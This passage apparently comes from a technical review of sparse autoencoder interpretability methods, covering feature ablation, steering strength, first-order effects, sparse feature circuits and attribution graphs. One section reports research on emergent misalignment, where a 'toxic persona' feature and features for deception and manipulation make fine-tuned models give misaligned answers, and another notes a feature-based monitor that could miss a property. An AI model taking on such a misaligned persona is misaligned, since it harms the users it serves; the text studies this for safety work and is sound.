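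In Llama 3.1 8B, almost no features in the first layers passed this test on the output side, but more than half did in the last layer. On the input side, pass rates were high in the early layers, and almost no features passed after the first third of the network. So an early feature may respond to a specific word without promoting any particular word. In Google's Gemma 2 models, which use the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, results were similar on the two sides, and about a quarter of features passed on the output side. The percentages depend on cut-offs that Liu and Deng set partly by inspection, but the trends across layers changed little when they moved the cut-offs.

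They then ablated 100 semantic features per tested layer, each on the prompt where it was most active. Each control was a non-semantic feature active at the same position, with a direction of similar length. In 88 to 100% of pairs, ablating the semantic feature changed the logit of its top token more. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1 for semantic features, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the controls. The effects would probably be smaller on ordinary text, because each semantic feature was tested at its strongest activation.

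Some features mainly affect attention. Liu and Deng calculated how a feature's direction changes the queries and keys in the next layer and picked out the features that should strongly affect where a head attends. Ablating features important for queries changed the relevant attention weights more than ablating matched controls in at least 93% of pairs. Neither a description of the activating texts nor a list of promoted tokens would reveal this role.

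### Why ordinary runs cannot determine the effect

To steer a model, people often choose features whose activity correlates with the behaviour of interest. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) proves that such correlations generally do not determine what effect changing a feature will have. This is true even with unlimited data and without the hidden common causes that confounded the pedestrian example.

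Imagine a network whose activation consists of two numbers that are equal on every ordinary input, so that it always has the form $(x, x)$. The output on ordinary inputs is always $x$. Many different networks would behave this way, including every member of the family

$$F_k(a_1, a_2) = a_2 + k\,(a_1 - a_2).$$

On ordinary inputs the bracket is zero, so $k$ does not affect the output. Every correlation or statistical test computed from ordinary runs therefore gives the same result for all these networks. But if an experimenter adds 1 to $a_1$, the output changes by $k$, which could be 0, 1 or −100, so even the sign of the effect cannot be determined from ordinary runs.

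The general proof works the same way. The differences between recorded activations span a set of directions. If the average edit points even slightly outside that set, one can add a linear term to the network that is zero on every recorded activation but shifts the effect of the edit by any amount. The altered network still matches every record, so the records do not determine the effect.

How much this matters in practice depends on how varied the activations are. Guo and colleagues grouped their test prompts by task, answer and length, with at most 11 prompts in a group. The recorded differences within a group therefore span at most ten dimensions, and in the median case almost the entire steering edit lay outside those dimensions. Larger groups would cover more directions. The proof also covers any smooth network that fits the data, although training may make some of these networks much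 more likely than others. It does not apply to an analyst who has the network's weights and can therefore calculate how the output responds to a change in any direction.

### First-order effects

This calculation uses the gradient $\nabla F(a)$, which describes how fast an output $F$ changes as each entry of the activation changes. For an intervention that adds an edit $\Delta(a)$, the first-order effect is

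$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(a) \cdot \nabla F(a)\big],$$

averaged over prompts. For zero ablation at a single position, the edit is $-c_i d_i$, so each prompt contributes $-c_i\, d_i \cdot \nabla F(a)$. A single backward pass through the network gives the gradient, and the same gradient serves for every feature.

The estimate assumes that the slope stays constant throughout the edit. Suppose the output is $s^2/10$, where $s$ is the activation's component along $(0.6, 0.8)$. At $s = 5.12$ the slope is 1.024. For steering by 0.1, the predicted increase in the output is 0.1024, close to the actual increase of 0.1034. For ablation, which sets $s$ to 0, the predicted change is $-5.12 \times 1.024 = -5.24$, twice the actual change of $-2.62$. The estimate still has the correct sign here, but it might not for a more irregular function.

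Guo and colleagues compared first-order effects with predictions from linear probes. A probe is a linear model fitted to ordinary runs. Here it predicts the log-probability of the correct answer from how strongly the final token's activation points along a feature's direction. In the $(x, x)$ example, a probe on the first number has a slope of 1, so it predicts that adding 1 to that number will raise the output by 1, whatever the value of $k$.

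They show that the difference between the two predictions has exactly three components. The first arises because a straight line fitted across prompts can have a different slope from the network's average slope. The second arises when a direction varies together with other things that the intervention doesn't change, as in the $(x, x)$ example. The third arises when the size of the edit and the network's sensitivity vary together. For example, suppose a feature has a coefficient of 1 on a tenth of prompts, the output has a slope of 2 along the feature's direction on those same prompts, and both are zero elsewhere. Multiplying the average coefficient by the average slope gives an ablation effect of $-0.1 \times 0.2 = -0.02$, but the true average is $-0.2$.

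The experiments covered four models, each with one autoencoder, and eleven tasks, such as naming capitals, giving antonyms and doing simple arithmetic. The table shows the median size of steering's first-order effect relative to the probe's prediction. It also shows how often each method gave the correct sign for single-feature ablations that had some effect.

| Model | First-order effect relative to probe's prediction | Correct sign: gradient | Correct sign: probe |
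|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4.6% | 92% | 21% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 3.2% | 91% | 22% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.8% | 93% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.2% | 97% | 35% |

The probe's sign predictions look worse than random guessing, partly because Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of zero as wrong. A probe that uses only the final token predicts zero whenever the feature is inactive at that token. In GPT-2 and the Gemma models, the probe predicted little or no change for about a third of the selected features, even though the first-order effect was not negligible. Probes that used averages over all positions removed most of this problem but still overestimated the effects.

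A feature ranked highly for a task can affect the model's output less than one ranked far lower. Given the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", Gemma 2 9B assigned "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Ablating the feature that a statistical method ranked first for the task barely changed the probability. Ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, although the edit was only a quarter as large. Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing their aggregate results, so it shows only that such cases exist.

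For small steering edits, the first-order effect was almost identical to the measured effect. When the edit was as large as the feature's strongest observed activation, the first-order effect usually had the correct sign. At five times that strength, it was off by more than half for most features. In 28 comparisons at the strongest observed activation, ranking by first-order effect picked the feature with the largest real effect 16 times, compared with three times for the statistical method and once for the probe's coefficient. Gradients are therefore much better than these two methods for choosing features, but the effect of a large edit still has to be measured by making the edit.

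### Features whose meaning is known

An ablation is easier to judge when the experimenter knows what effect to expect. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, therefore studied features tied to a single token (a word or word piece). If such a feature matters, ablating it should lower the logit of its token. To find these features, they looked for directions that closely matched the embedding of one token and no other.

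Cho and colleagues ablated features at every layer in seven combinations of model and public autoencoder. The autoencoders came from several families trained in different ways. Each test used text from a set of 4,096 passages and kept the reconstruction error. As controls, they ablated random features from the same autoencoder with similar average activity. Ablating the single-token features lowered their token's logit significantly more than ablating the controls in 178 of 208 layers. Because they had selected the features by geometry, they also compared them with other features that were equally close to a token embedding, and the difference remained significant in eight of nine tests.

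This is good evidence of a specific effect, but "necessary" in the title is too strong for many of these features. Just over half were for ordinary nouns, and ablating them lowered the logit by only 0.063 on average. About 13% of the noun features changed it by more than 0.1. Features for numbers had a much larger effect, averaging 0.52, and more than half of them changed the logit by more than 0.1.

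The effects also depended on depth. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating features in the last quarter of the layers changed the token's logit 13 to 30 times as much as ablating features in the first quarter. Early ablations had small effects on the final logit but caused more disruption in the layers in between, so looking only at the output would underestimate the early features' role.

Cho and colleagues also checked the token's rank right after the ablation by applying the unembedding to the edited layer. The rank stayed within twice its original value for 96 to 98% of features with the LlamaScope autoencoders, but for only 62 to 71% with the GemmaScope autoencoders for Gemma 2. They conclude that LlamaScope features are locally redundant and that the training recipe probably explains the difference. However, the full-depth LlamaScope tests all used Llama models and the GemmaScope tests all used Gemma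 models, so the difference could also come from the underlying models. GemmaScope features in the smaller Gemma 3 1B reached 91%, which also counts against a simple difference between the two families. A stable rank may not indicate redundancy either, since the feature could have contributed little before it was ablated.

Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, used a toy network whose true properties were all known and which stored 22 of them well in eight dimensions. For each property, Bal found the autoencoder feature with the most similar direction, presented inputs that had only that property, and ablated the feature. In a poor autoencoder that allowed 13 active features, 17 of the 22 matched features were never active on these inputs, so ablating them had no effect. In a good autoencoder that allowed four, two of the 22 were never active, although their directions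 matched those of the properties almost perfectly.

The abstract reports the first result as "up to 77%" of features that pass a standard similarity test, but the 77% refers to all matched pairs, and Bal identifies only one of the 17 as having passed. He repeated the experiment with a more reproducible training procedure. Among the features that passed the test, three of 18 were inactive in the poor autoencoder and two of 22 in the good one. These figures are more relevant, though each comes from one training run.

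In most of these cases, the network stored two properties in opposite directions, as in the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues. The autoencoder learned one feature for the pair, whose coefficient was positive for one property and zero for the other. Bal's test ignored the sign of the similarity, so it wrongly counted the feature as a match for both.

Steering with these features still worked. Adding a negative multiple of the direction increased the second property and left the others almost unchanged. So a feature can have no effect when ablated but a strong effect when used for steering, and a monitor that checked whether the feature was active would never detect the second property. Bal found one inactive feature among seven matches in GPT-2 small, a sample too small to estimate how common the problem is in language models.

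### How strong an intervention should be

Two interventions can differ in strength as well as in what they change, which makes their effects hard to compare. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, examined this with sentences whose subject was singular or plural, so that the next word should be "is" or "are". For a fixed group $G$ of features, they patched the values from one sentence into the other:

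$$\tilde a = a + \sum_{i \in G} (c_i' - c_i)\, d_i .$$

Zhang and colleagues did this once with the coefficients from the autoencoder's encoder and once with coefficients from a direct search for the best reconstruction. When the two sets of coefficients differ, as in the previous section's example, the patches can differ in both direction and length. To compare the patches fairly, Zhang and colleagues rescaled the second to the same length as the first.

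They matched the strength of the two patches in two ways, first by total length and then by the KL divergence between the model's output probabilities before and after patching. On 304 new test cases with Llama 3.1 8B, they measured how far each patch shifted the difference between the logits of the two answers. The shifts differed by 0.181 on average when the patches were matched for length, and by 0.021 when they were matched for KL divergence. The original patch made the model prefer the other sentence's answer in 175 cases. The length-matched patch failed to do this in 11 of those cases and did it in one additional case, while the KL-matched patch produced the same preference as the original in every case.

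The closer agreement is partly expected, because KL matching uses the same outputs as the comparison. When Zhang and colleagues excluded the two answer words from the KL calculation, the average difference was 0.029, so most of the improvement remained. The advantage also varied with the task. On 24 inputs that tested "himself" against "herself", matching the length separately at each token position worked best, with a difference of 0.012, compared with 0.047 for KL matching.

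A tougher test used codes that reconstructed the activations at least as well as the original codes and gave patches of the same length at every position, but in a different direction. The effects then differed by 0.752 on average. Scaling to equal KL divergence reduced this difference to 0.028, but no suitable scale was found in 26 of the 504 attempts. Anyone claiming that two codes have the same causal effect therefore has to state how they defined equal strength. Even close agreement between the codes does not show that either describes how the model handles grammar.

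Some features may not respond at any reasonable strength. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) tested a range of strengths and recorded the strength at which each feature began to have the desired effect. In a 9-billion-parameter model, 2.7% of features at layer 20 and 46% at layer 36 did not respond within that range. Failure to steer at one fixed strength is therefore weak evidence that a feature has no causal role.

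### Activations that no input would produce

Stronger edits are also more likely to create an activation the network would never produce by itself. Harradon and colleagues hoped that decoding an edited code would keep activations realistic, but didn't test this. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that edited activations often differ from natural ones across many intervention methods. It distinguishes harmless divergence, in directions that don't affect the later layers, from "pernicious" divergence, which activates a mechanism the network does not normally use.

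A hypothetical network with three numbers in its activation shows how the second kind can produce a convincing result. Let $h$ be 1 if a property is present and −1 if it is absent. Natural activations have the form $(h, 0, h)$, and the output is

$$2a_2 + a_3 .$$

The network uses the third number to represent the property. It ignores the first number, and the second is always zero on natural inputs.

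Now we patch the component along $(1, 1, 0)$ from an input with the property into an input without it. This adds $(1, 1, 0)$ to the activation, changing it from $(-1, 0, -1)$ to $(0, 1, -1)$. The output changes from −1 to 1, the value for an input with the property. The patch worked by changing the second number, which the network never uses on natural inputs, so the result can wrongly suggest that the network represents the property along $(1, 1, 0)$.

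The size of the departure from natural activations would not reveal the error, because adding $(1, 0, 0)$ moves the first number just as far from its normal relation to the others without changing the output. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) adds that in a real network, nobody knows in advance which interventions succeed for the right reason, so a detection method cannot be checked against known answers. It notes that Makelov and colleagues constructed a concrete case of this illusion and that Wu and colleagues questioned how often such cases arise in practice.

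Unrealistic activations are thus common, but how often they lead to wrong conclusions is unknown. Making small edits and using values recorded on real inputs reduce the risk but do not remove it. In the example, the patched component comes from a real input, but the combination is still impossible.

Overlap between features creates a related problem. In the earlier three-feature example, the directions $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$ overlap by 0.8, so adding 5 units of the second to an activation also raises the encoder's score for the first by 4. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, derive a bound on how far such spill-over can change the output. If steering has strength $\delta$, the part of the bound due to the intervention is proportional to

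$$\delta^2 \sum_{j \ne i} (d_i \cdot d_j)^2 .$$

Doubling the strength therefore quadruples this part, and it is zero if the steered direction is perpendicular to all the others. The derivation assumes that the output depends on the features in a simple way, so real transformers tend to behave like this but may not always.

Miller and colleagues trained an autoencoder with a penalty on overlapping directions, inserted it halfway through Gemma 2 2B, and fine-tuned the model with the autoencoder in place. They then replaced the feature for the name "Mike" with one for the prefix "aqua" while the model solved a problem about how many pages Mike writes in a year. The model wrote about "Aquaman" and still reached the correct answer, 624. The penalty did not noticeably reduce accuracy on mathematical problems. The method is a promising way to build a model whose features people can edit separately,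 but the result does not show that features in the original Gemma model were separate, because the fine-tuning changed the model.

### The "toxic persona" feature

OpenAI used feature steering to study emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a language model on a narrow task makes it behave harmfully in unrelated areas. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports a search for sparse autoencoder features that could produce this behaviour. The researchers steered the original model with individual features, and feature 10 was the most effective at making it misaligned.

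To work out what this feature represents, they first looked at when it was active. The documents in the model's training data that activated it most strongly contained quotes from morally questionable characters. The jailbreak prompts (attempts to make a model ignore its rules) that activated it most strongly were written to persuade the model that the assistant was a different kind of character. They then read what the model wrote when they activated the feature artificially. They concluded that the feature represents a simulated character with consistent traits and named it the "toxic persona" feature.

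This combination is stronger evidence than a label alone because it covers both when the feature is active and what it does. The evidence that the feature represents a persona, rather than toxic language in general, is less direct. A villain's quote contains both a character and hostile speech, so it would activate a feature for either. The jailbreak prompts fit the persona interpretation better because they are all attempts to change who is speaking.

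Steering the original model towards misalignment shows that the feature can cause the behaviour, but not that fine-tuning causes the behaviour through this feature. Showing that requires intervening in the opposite direction on a model that fine-tuning has already made misaligned. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports both kinds of experiment on four openly available models.

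After harmful fine-tuning, the models' features related to jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation became more active, while those related to safety and the assistant's identity became less active. Steering with single features made normal models give misaligned answers in up to 62% of cases, and brought the misaligned models' rates almost back to their original levels. Success in both directions makes it considerably more likely that harmful fine-tuning causes misalignment through features of this kind.

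Steering against a persona could make any model more cautious, including one that had become misaligned for another reason, so some uncertainty remains about how misalignment arises without intervention. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for the origin of these features and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. To show that such stories created the features, someone would have to train a model without the stories and check whether the features still appeared.

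### Sparse autoencoders against simple baselines

The persona study shows that some features steer a model well, but simpler methods can also find useful directions. One method subtracts the average activation on texts without a concept from the average on texts with it, then adds the difference to new activations. *AxBench* (2025) tested whether steering could make a model include a given concept in its responses to ordinary instructions, and reported that even simple baselines outperformed sparse autoencoders.

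*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025), by Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, attributes much of this result to poor feature selection. Researchers who choose a feature by the texts that activate it may pick one that responds to a concept but does little to make the model write about it. Arad and colleagues therefore give each feature an output score. They apply the unembedding to the feature's direction to find the tokens it should promote, then check how well its actual effect on the model's output matches them.

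To test the score, Arad and colleagues steered Gemma 2 2B and 9B with each feature, generating up to 20 tokens from each of 50 short prompts. They measured how often words related to the concept appeared and chose the steering strength that best balanced this with fluency. Excluding features with low output scores improved the average result, even in later layers, where features tend to affect the output more directly. As a control, they excluded the same number of random features. They argue that better feature selection closes much of the gap to the other methods.

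The score and the test partly overlap, because the score rewards features that promote their own top tokens and the test rewards features that make related words appear. This is reasonable if the goal is to control what a model writes, but it makes the test result weaker evidence that the model uses the selected features when it writes about the concept.

Later work supports the view that the choice of features matters. Guo and colleagues' results, which use gradients rather than a feature's top tokens, also support it. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found across several tasks that the features with the highest activation statistics were not the best for steering. Features whose directions resembled that of a probe for the behaviour tended to steer about equally well, as one would expect if the autoencoder had split one property among several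 features. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) claims that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines, based on tests with AxBench's ratings on two layers of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B.

Steering is an incomplete test of an explanation. A direction that steers well may still mix several concepts, and a feature in an early layer that detects a word may be essential to how a model processes a sentence but useless for making the model produce that word.

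## Building a causal graph from features

Measuring a feature's effect on the output doesn't show which other features it acts through. An early-layer feature that detects a word may affect the output only by activating another feature ten layers later. To explain the output, an analyst has to find both features and the connection between them. Harradon and colleagues decided in advance which concepts their graph would connect. Later methods start with thousands of active features and select the features and connections that matter for a given output.

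*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) keeps the original network and uses gradients to estimate effects inside it. Ameisen and colleagues build a simplified copy of the network for a single prompt, so they can calculate exactly what one feature contributes to the next within the copy. But the copy may not arrive at the output in the same way as the network.

### Sparse feature circuits

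Marks and colleagues worked with Pythia-70M, a small language model with six layers. They trained autoencoders on the output of every attention layer, the output of every MLP layer and the residual stream after every layer. Each had 64 times as many features as the activation has dimensions. They then wrote each activation as

$$a = b + \sum_i c_i d_i + \epsilon, \qquad \epsilon = a - \hat a .$$

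The right-hand side equals the original activation, so the network's output stays the same. But the coefficients and the reconstruction error $\epsilon$ are now steps in the computation, which means an experimenter can change them or take gradients with respect to them. Each coefficient at each token position becomes a node in the graph, as does each error. The errors accounted for 1 to 15% of the variance in the activations.

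The software has to treat the error $\epsilon = a - \hat a$ as a constant when it computes a feature's gradient. If it recalculated the error after each change to a feature, the new error would cancel the change, and every feature would seem to have no effect.

To measure a node's importance, Marks and colleagues compare two inputs that differ in one respect, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". The output measure $m$ is the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is". The indirect effect of a node $v$ is the change in $m$ on the first input when the node takes its value from the second:

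$$\mathrm{IE}(v) = m(x_{\text{clean}} \mid do(v = v_{\text{patch}})) - m(x_{\text{clean}}).$$

This is the patching intervention from the previous section. An exact calculation needs a separate run for every node, so they estimate the effect from gradients. The simplest estimate is the first-order effect,

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}(v) = \nabla_v m\big|_{v_{\text{clean}}} \cdot (v_{\text{patch}} - v_{\text{clean}}),$$

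which takes two forward passes and one backward pass for all nodes together. It was generally accurate but underestimated effects in the first MLP layer and the early residual stream. Marks and colleagues therefore used integrated gradients, which average the gradient over $N = 10$ points between the two values:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}_{\text{ig}}(v) = \Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\alpha} \nabla_v m\big|_{\alpha v_{\text{clean}} + (1-\alpha) v_{\text{patch}}}\Big) \cdot (v_{\text{patch}} - v_{\text{clean}}), \qquad \alpha = 0, \tfrac{1}{N}, \dots, \tfrac{N-1}{N}.$$

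The paper's formula leaves out the division by $N$ needed for an average. In the earlier example with an output of $s^2/10$, reducing $s$ from 5.12 to zero changed the output by $-2.62$, but the first-order estimate was $-5.24$. Integrated gradients with ten points gave an estimate of $-2.36$. The extra accuracy takes more computation because nodes that influence one another need separate passes.

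An edge from node $u$ to a later node $d$ measures the part of $u$'s effect on the output that passes through $d$:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}(u \to d) = \nabla_d m \;\nabla_u d \;(u_{\text{patch}} - u_{\text{clean}}).$$

If patching raises $u$ by 2, each unit of $u$ raises $d$ by 0.5, and each unit of $d$ raises $m$ by 0.3, the edge has an effect of $2 \times 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.3$. This formula applies to edges from the residual stream into an attention or MLP layer and to edges from such a layer back into the stream.

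A feature in the stream can also reach the stream one layer later directly, because each layer adds its result to what is already there. The full derivative between two such nodes also includes the routes through the attention and MLP layers, which already have their own edges. Marks and colleagues therefore subtract the contribution of each intermediate node $k$:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}(u \to d) = \nabla_d m \Big(\nabla_u d - \sum_k \nabla_k d \,\nabla_u k\Big)(u_{\text{patch}} - u_{\text{clean}}).$$

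They average the effects over many pairs of inputs and keep the nodes and edges whose average effects exceed a threshold in magnitude, with one threshold for nodes and another for edges. If all the sentences follow one template, the same feature at two token positions counts as two nodes. For mixed text, they add up a feature's effects over all positions before averaging.

### A circuit for subject-verb agreement

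One of their circuits explains how Pythia-70M continues "The athlete that the managers like". The next verb should be "does", to agree with "athlete", but the plural noun "managers" is closer. With a threshold of 0.1 for nodes and 0.01 for edges, the circuit has 86 nodes, some of which are reconstruction errors. Because $m$ is a difference of log-probabilities, a node has to change the ratio of the two verbs' probabilities by roughly 10% to be included.

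Some features activate on the subject and detect whether it is singular or plural. Others activate on the next word and detect the start of a relative clause. Attention layers then bring the subject's number to the last word of the clause, where further features promote verbs of the matching form. Marks and colleagues describe two pathways that both begin by detecting the subject's number. One promotes matching verb forms in general, while the other uses the features for clause boundaries to move the number to the end of the clause.

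The circuit for sentences like "The secretaries near the cars" shares more than 85% of its features with this one. Pythia-70M therefore seems to treat relative clauses and prepositional phrases in much the same way when they separate a subject from its verb. The overlap with simpler sentences is smaller.

Machine learning researchers interested in AI safety rated units for interpretability on a scale from 0 to 100. The most important features in this circuit averaged 62.3, random features 52.8, and the most important neurons 30.2. People without the raters' background might find the features harder to understand.

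The 86-node circuit is small enough to label by hand, but its faithfulness score (explained in the next section) is only 0.21. The circuit includes the largest contributions to the behaviour and leaves out many smaller ones that matter in combination.

Marks and colleagues also built thousands of circuits without choosing the behaviours themselves. They grouped pieces of text that Pythia-70M seemed to process in similar ways. They had no second input to patch from, so they measured each node's effect by setting it to zero. In one group, the model continued numbered sequences such as "Chapter 1", "Chapter 2", "Chapter 3". Its circuit combined features for a repeated context around a specific number with general features for moving to the next item. These fed into a feature in the last layer that turned "3" into "4" in such lists.

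### From a replacement model to a local one

The edges in a sparse feature circuit remain estimates because the signal passes through the MLP's nonlinear neurons. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this by replacing the MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). In this replacement model, attention works as usual, but every MLP output comes from the transcoder's features.

With the largest transcoder, the replacement model gave the same most likely next token as the original 18-layer research network on 50% of prompts. The prompts were randomly sampled from ordinary training-style text, keeping only positions where the original network predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence. This filter removed easy predictions, so agreement on unfiltered text may well be higher. It also removed every position where the original network was wrong, so the 50% figure doesn't show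 how well the replacement model reproduces mistakes.

The transcoder saw only the original network's activations during training, so its errors can accumulate from layer to layer in the replacement model. A model that gives a different answer half the time is a poor basis for explaining a particular output. For each prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model in which

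1. transcoder features still replace the MLP layers, but each MLP output also receives a constant vector equal to the reconstruction error recorded on this prompt;
2. every attention head uses the attention weights recorded in the original network;
3. every normalisation step uses the divisor recorded in the original network.

Before a layer reads the residual stream, the network normalises the activation by dividing it by a measure of its size, a step the earlier description of the transformer left out. Normalisation is nonlinear because the divisor depends on the activation, but it becomes linear if we hold the divisor fixed. An attention head is also linear if we fix its attention weights, and the residual stream just adds its inputs. The only remaining nonlinear step is then the JumpReLU, which turns a feature's score, or pre-activation, into its coefficient.

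The local model reproduces all of the original model's activations and output scores exactly on this prompt because it adds back the transcoder's recorded errors. Even a bad transcoder would match this way, so the match provides no evidence that the features describe the right mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and may differ from it elsewhere.

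### How the edges add up

An attribution graph has four kinds of nodes: token embeddings, active features, errors and possible output tokens. For a source feature $s$ at layer $\ell_s$ and a target feature $t$ at layer $\ell_t$, the edge is

$$G_{s \to t} = c_s \sum_{\ell = \ell_s}^{\ell_t - 1} e_t \cdot J_\ell\, d_s^{(\ell)} .$$

Here $d_s^{(\ell)}$ is the vector that feature $s$ writes at layer $\ell$, and $e_t$ is the target's encoder vector. The matrix $J_\ell$ maps a vector at the source's token position to one at the target's, summing over all paths through the residual stream and the fixed attention heads. If both features are on the same token and no path between them goes through an attention head, the edge reduces to the product of directions used with simple transcoders, apart from normalisation.

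Because everything between the features is linear, the target's score is the sum of its incoming edges:

$$h_t = \sum_s G_{s \to t}.$$

Transcoders with constant terms in their encoders add a constant to this sum.

For example, suppose a feature on an earlier token has a coefficient of 10 and writes along $(1, 0)$. A head gives this token an attention weight of 0.5 and turns $(1, 0)$ into $(0, 1)$, so it adds $(0, 5)$ at the target's token. The embedding there is $(1, 1)$, an earlier reconstruction error adds $(0, 1)$, and nothing else contributes. The residual stream is then $(1, 7)$. Its root mean square is 5, so normalisation divides by 5. If the target's encoder vector is $(1, 2)$, the edges are

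$$\frac{(0,5)\cdot(1,2)}{5} = 2, \qquad \frac{(1,1)\cdot(1,2)}{5} = 0.6, \qquad \frac{(0,1)\cdot(1,2)}{5} = 0.4,$$

and the target's score is 3.

The edges explain how this score arises, but they may not predict how it changes when a feature changes. If someone halves the source's coefficient, the local model predicts a score of 2. A network that recalculated its normalisation would divide $(1, 4.5)$ by 3.26, giving a score of about 3.07, slightly higher than before. The example exaggerates the problem, because one feature affects the divisor much less when the stream has thousands of dimensions, but it shows why even an exact account of one run needs testing.

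The two constructions differ in these ways:

| | Sparse feature circuit | Attribution graph |
|---|---|---|
| Network | the original, with features and errors written into it | a copy with transcoder features in place of the MLPs |
| Input | usually many pairs of sentences | one prompt |
| An edge measures | an effect on the final output through one connection | a contribution to the next node's score |
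| Accuracy | an estimate for the original network | exact for the copy |
| Attention weights | gradients pass through them | fixed |

The linear rule also explains why graphs for addition need an intermediate kind of feature. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers, a feature's score is the sum of contributions from each number, if the attention weights are the same for every problem. Writing $h(a, b)$ for the score on $a + b$, we have

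$$h(1, 4) + h(2, 3) = h(1, 3) + h(2, 4).$$

A feature that is active on both $1 + 4$ and $2 + 3$ must therefore also be active on $1 + 3$ or $2 + 4$. So the network needs more than one step to compute a general "the sum is 5" feature from features for the two numbers. Ameisen and colleagues found features that work like entries in a lookup table, such as features for one number ending in 6 and the other in 9, which feed into features for sums ending in 5.

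### Pruning the graph

A token typically has around a hundred active features, and even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. Pruning starts by replacing each edge with its absolute value and scaling the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. If $M$ is the resulting matrix, the influence of one node on another over all possible paths is an entry of

$$B = M + M^2 + M^3 + \dots = (I - M)^{-1} - I .$$

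For example, if an output token has two incoming edges of $+6$ and $-4$, they count as 0.6 and 0.4. A feature that supplies half the input to the source of the first edge and none to the source of the second has an influence of $0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.3$. If there are several possible output tokens, the method weights them by their probabilities.

Ameisen and colleagues keep the most influential nodes that together account for 80% of the total influence, then the edges that account for 98% of what remains. This typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges, and reduces the explained behaviour by about 20%. They chose the thresholds by hand to make the graphs manageable.

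"Explained behaviour" here refers to a completeness score calculated from the graph. It measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from other nodes in the graph, with removed nodes counted as errors. Nobody removes the other features from the network to see whether the behaviour survives. For the prompt "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the model completes with "SG", different node thresholds gave these results:

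| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

The completeness score counts each explained step, even if an error interrupts the path further back. The replacement score is stricter and counts only influence that can be traced through features all the way from the prompt to the output. On a sentence ending in "telephone", a CLT and separate transcoders for each layer had similar completeness scores (0.80 and 0.78), but the CLT had a higher replacement score (0.61 versus 0.37).

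Part of the CLT's advantage may come from shorter paths, which leave fewer places for errors to enter. On a prompt about capital cities, the average path length was 2.3 with the CLT and 3.7 with separate transcoders. For "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the separate transcoders produced a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features, which the CLT reduced to features in the first layer. Their graph also had Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing one another, a loop that the CLT's graph omits. If the original network contains that loop, the CLT has oversimplified the computation, which is a risk of writing to several layers.

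### Reading the acronym graph

In their main example, Ameisen and colleagues gave the 18-layer network the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and it completed the invented acronym with "DAG". The three letters form a single token, so the network has to combine them before it produces any output.

The graph has a path from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to the output. Features for "Digital" lead to features that promote a D in the first remaining position. Features for "Analytics" and "Group" do the same for A in the second position and G in the third. Attention heads carry the information from each word to the end of the prompt. In the later layers, features for single letters feed into features for "DA" followed by another letter, and then into features for the complete "DAG", which raise the score of the output token.

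Each group of word features also has a direct edge to the output. Features that are active because the text is inside an acronym, or because an N has already begun one, also raise the score of "DAG". The word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where the attention heads attend, an effect that would not appear in the edges.

This simple account depends on grouping features by hand. Three features were active on "Digital", each responding to the word in different spellings or contexts. For this prompt, only the first letter matters, and all three have positive edges to the same later features, so Ameisen and colleagues combined them into one "supernode". The supernode that promotes an initial D contains six features, while the one that promotes a middle A contains one. They tried to automate the grouping but found no method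 that covered all the cases they needed.

Features also need to be grouped because they are often narrower than their labels suggest. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. A graph for any one of these prompts could contain a node labelled "say 'during'" whose feature is inactive on the other eleven.

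### Inactive features and errors

An attribution graph normally shows only active features, but a feature can also matter because something kept it inactive. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that lead it to decline to answer, and features for familiar people suppress these features. A graph that explains why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan has to include the suppressed features. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented person, "Michael Batkin", and including features active on either.

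Sparse feature circuits include suppressed features without extra work when they use pairs of inputs. A feature that is inactive on the first input but active on the second has a nonzero difference $v_{\text{patch}} - v_{\text{clean}}$, so it can have a large indirect effect. However, the analyst has to choose a second input that activates the suppressed feature, and may not know in advance which inputs do.

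Combining many prompts into one graph does not solve this problem either. Such a graph uses connections calculated from the transcoder's weights, including the strong but irrelevant ones between features that never occur together. Ameisen and colleagues reduce the importance of the irrelevant ones by multiplying the weight $V_{ij}$ between features $i$ and $j$ by a measure of how often they occur together:

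$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[c_i c_j]}{\mathbb{E}[c_j]}\, V_{ij} .$$

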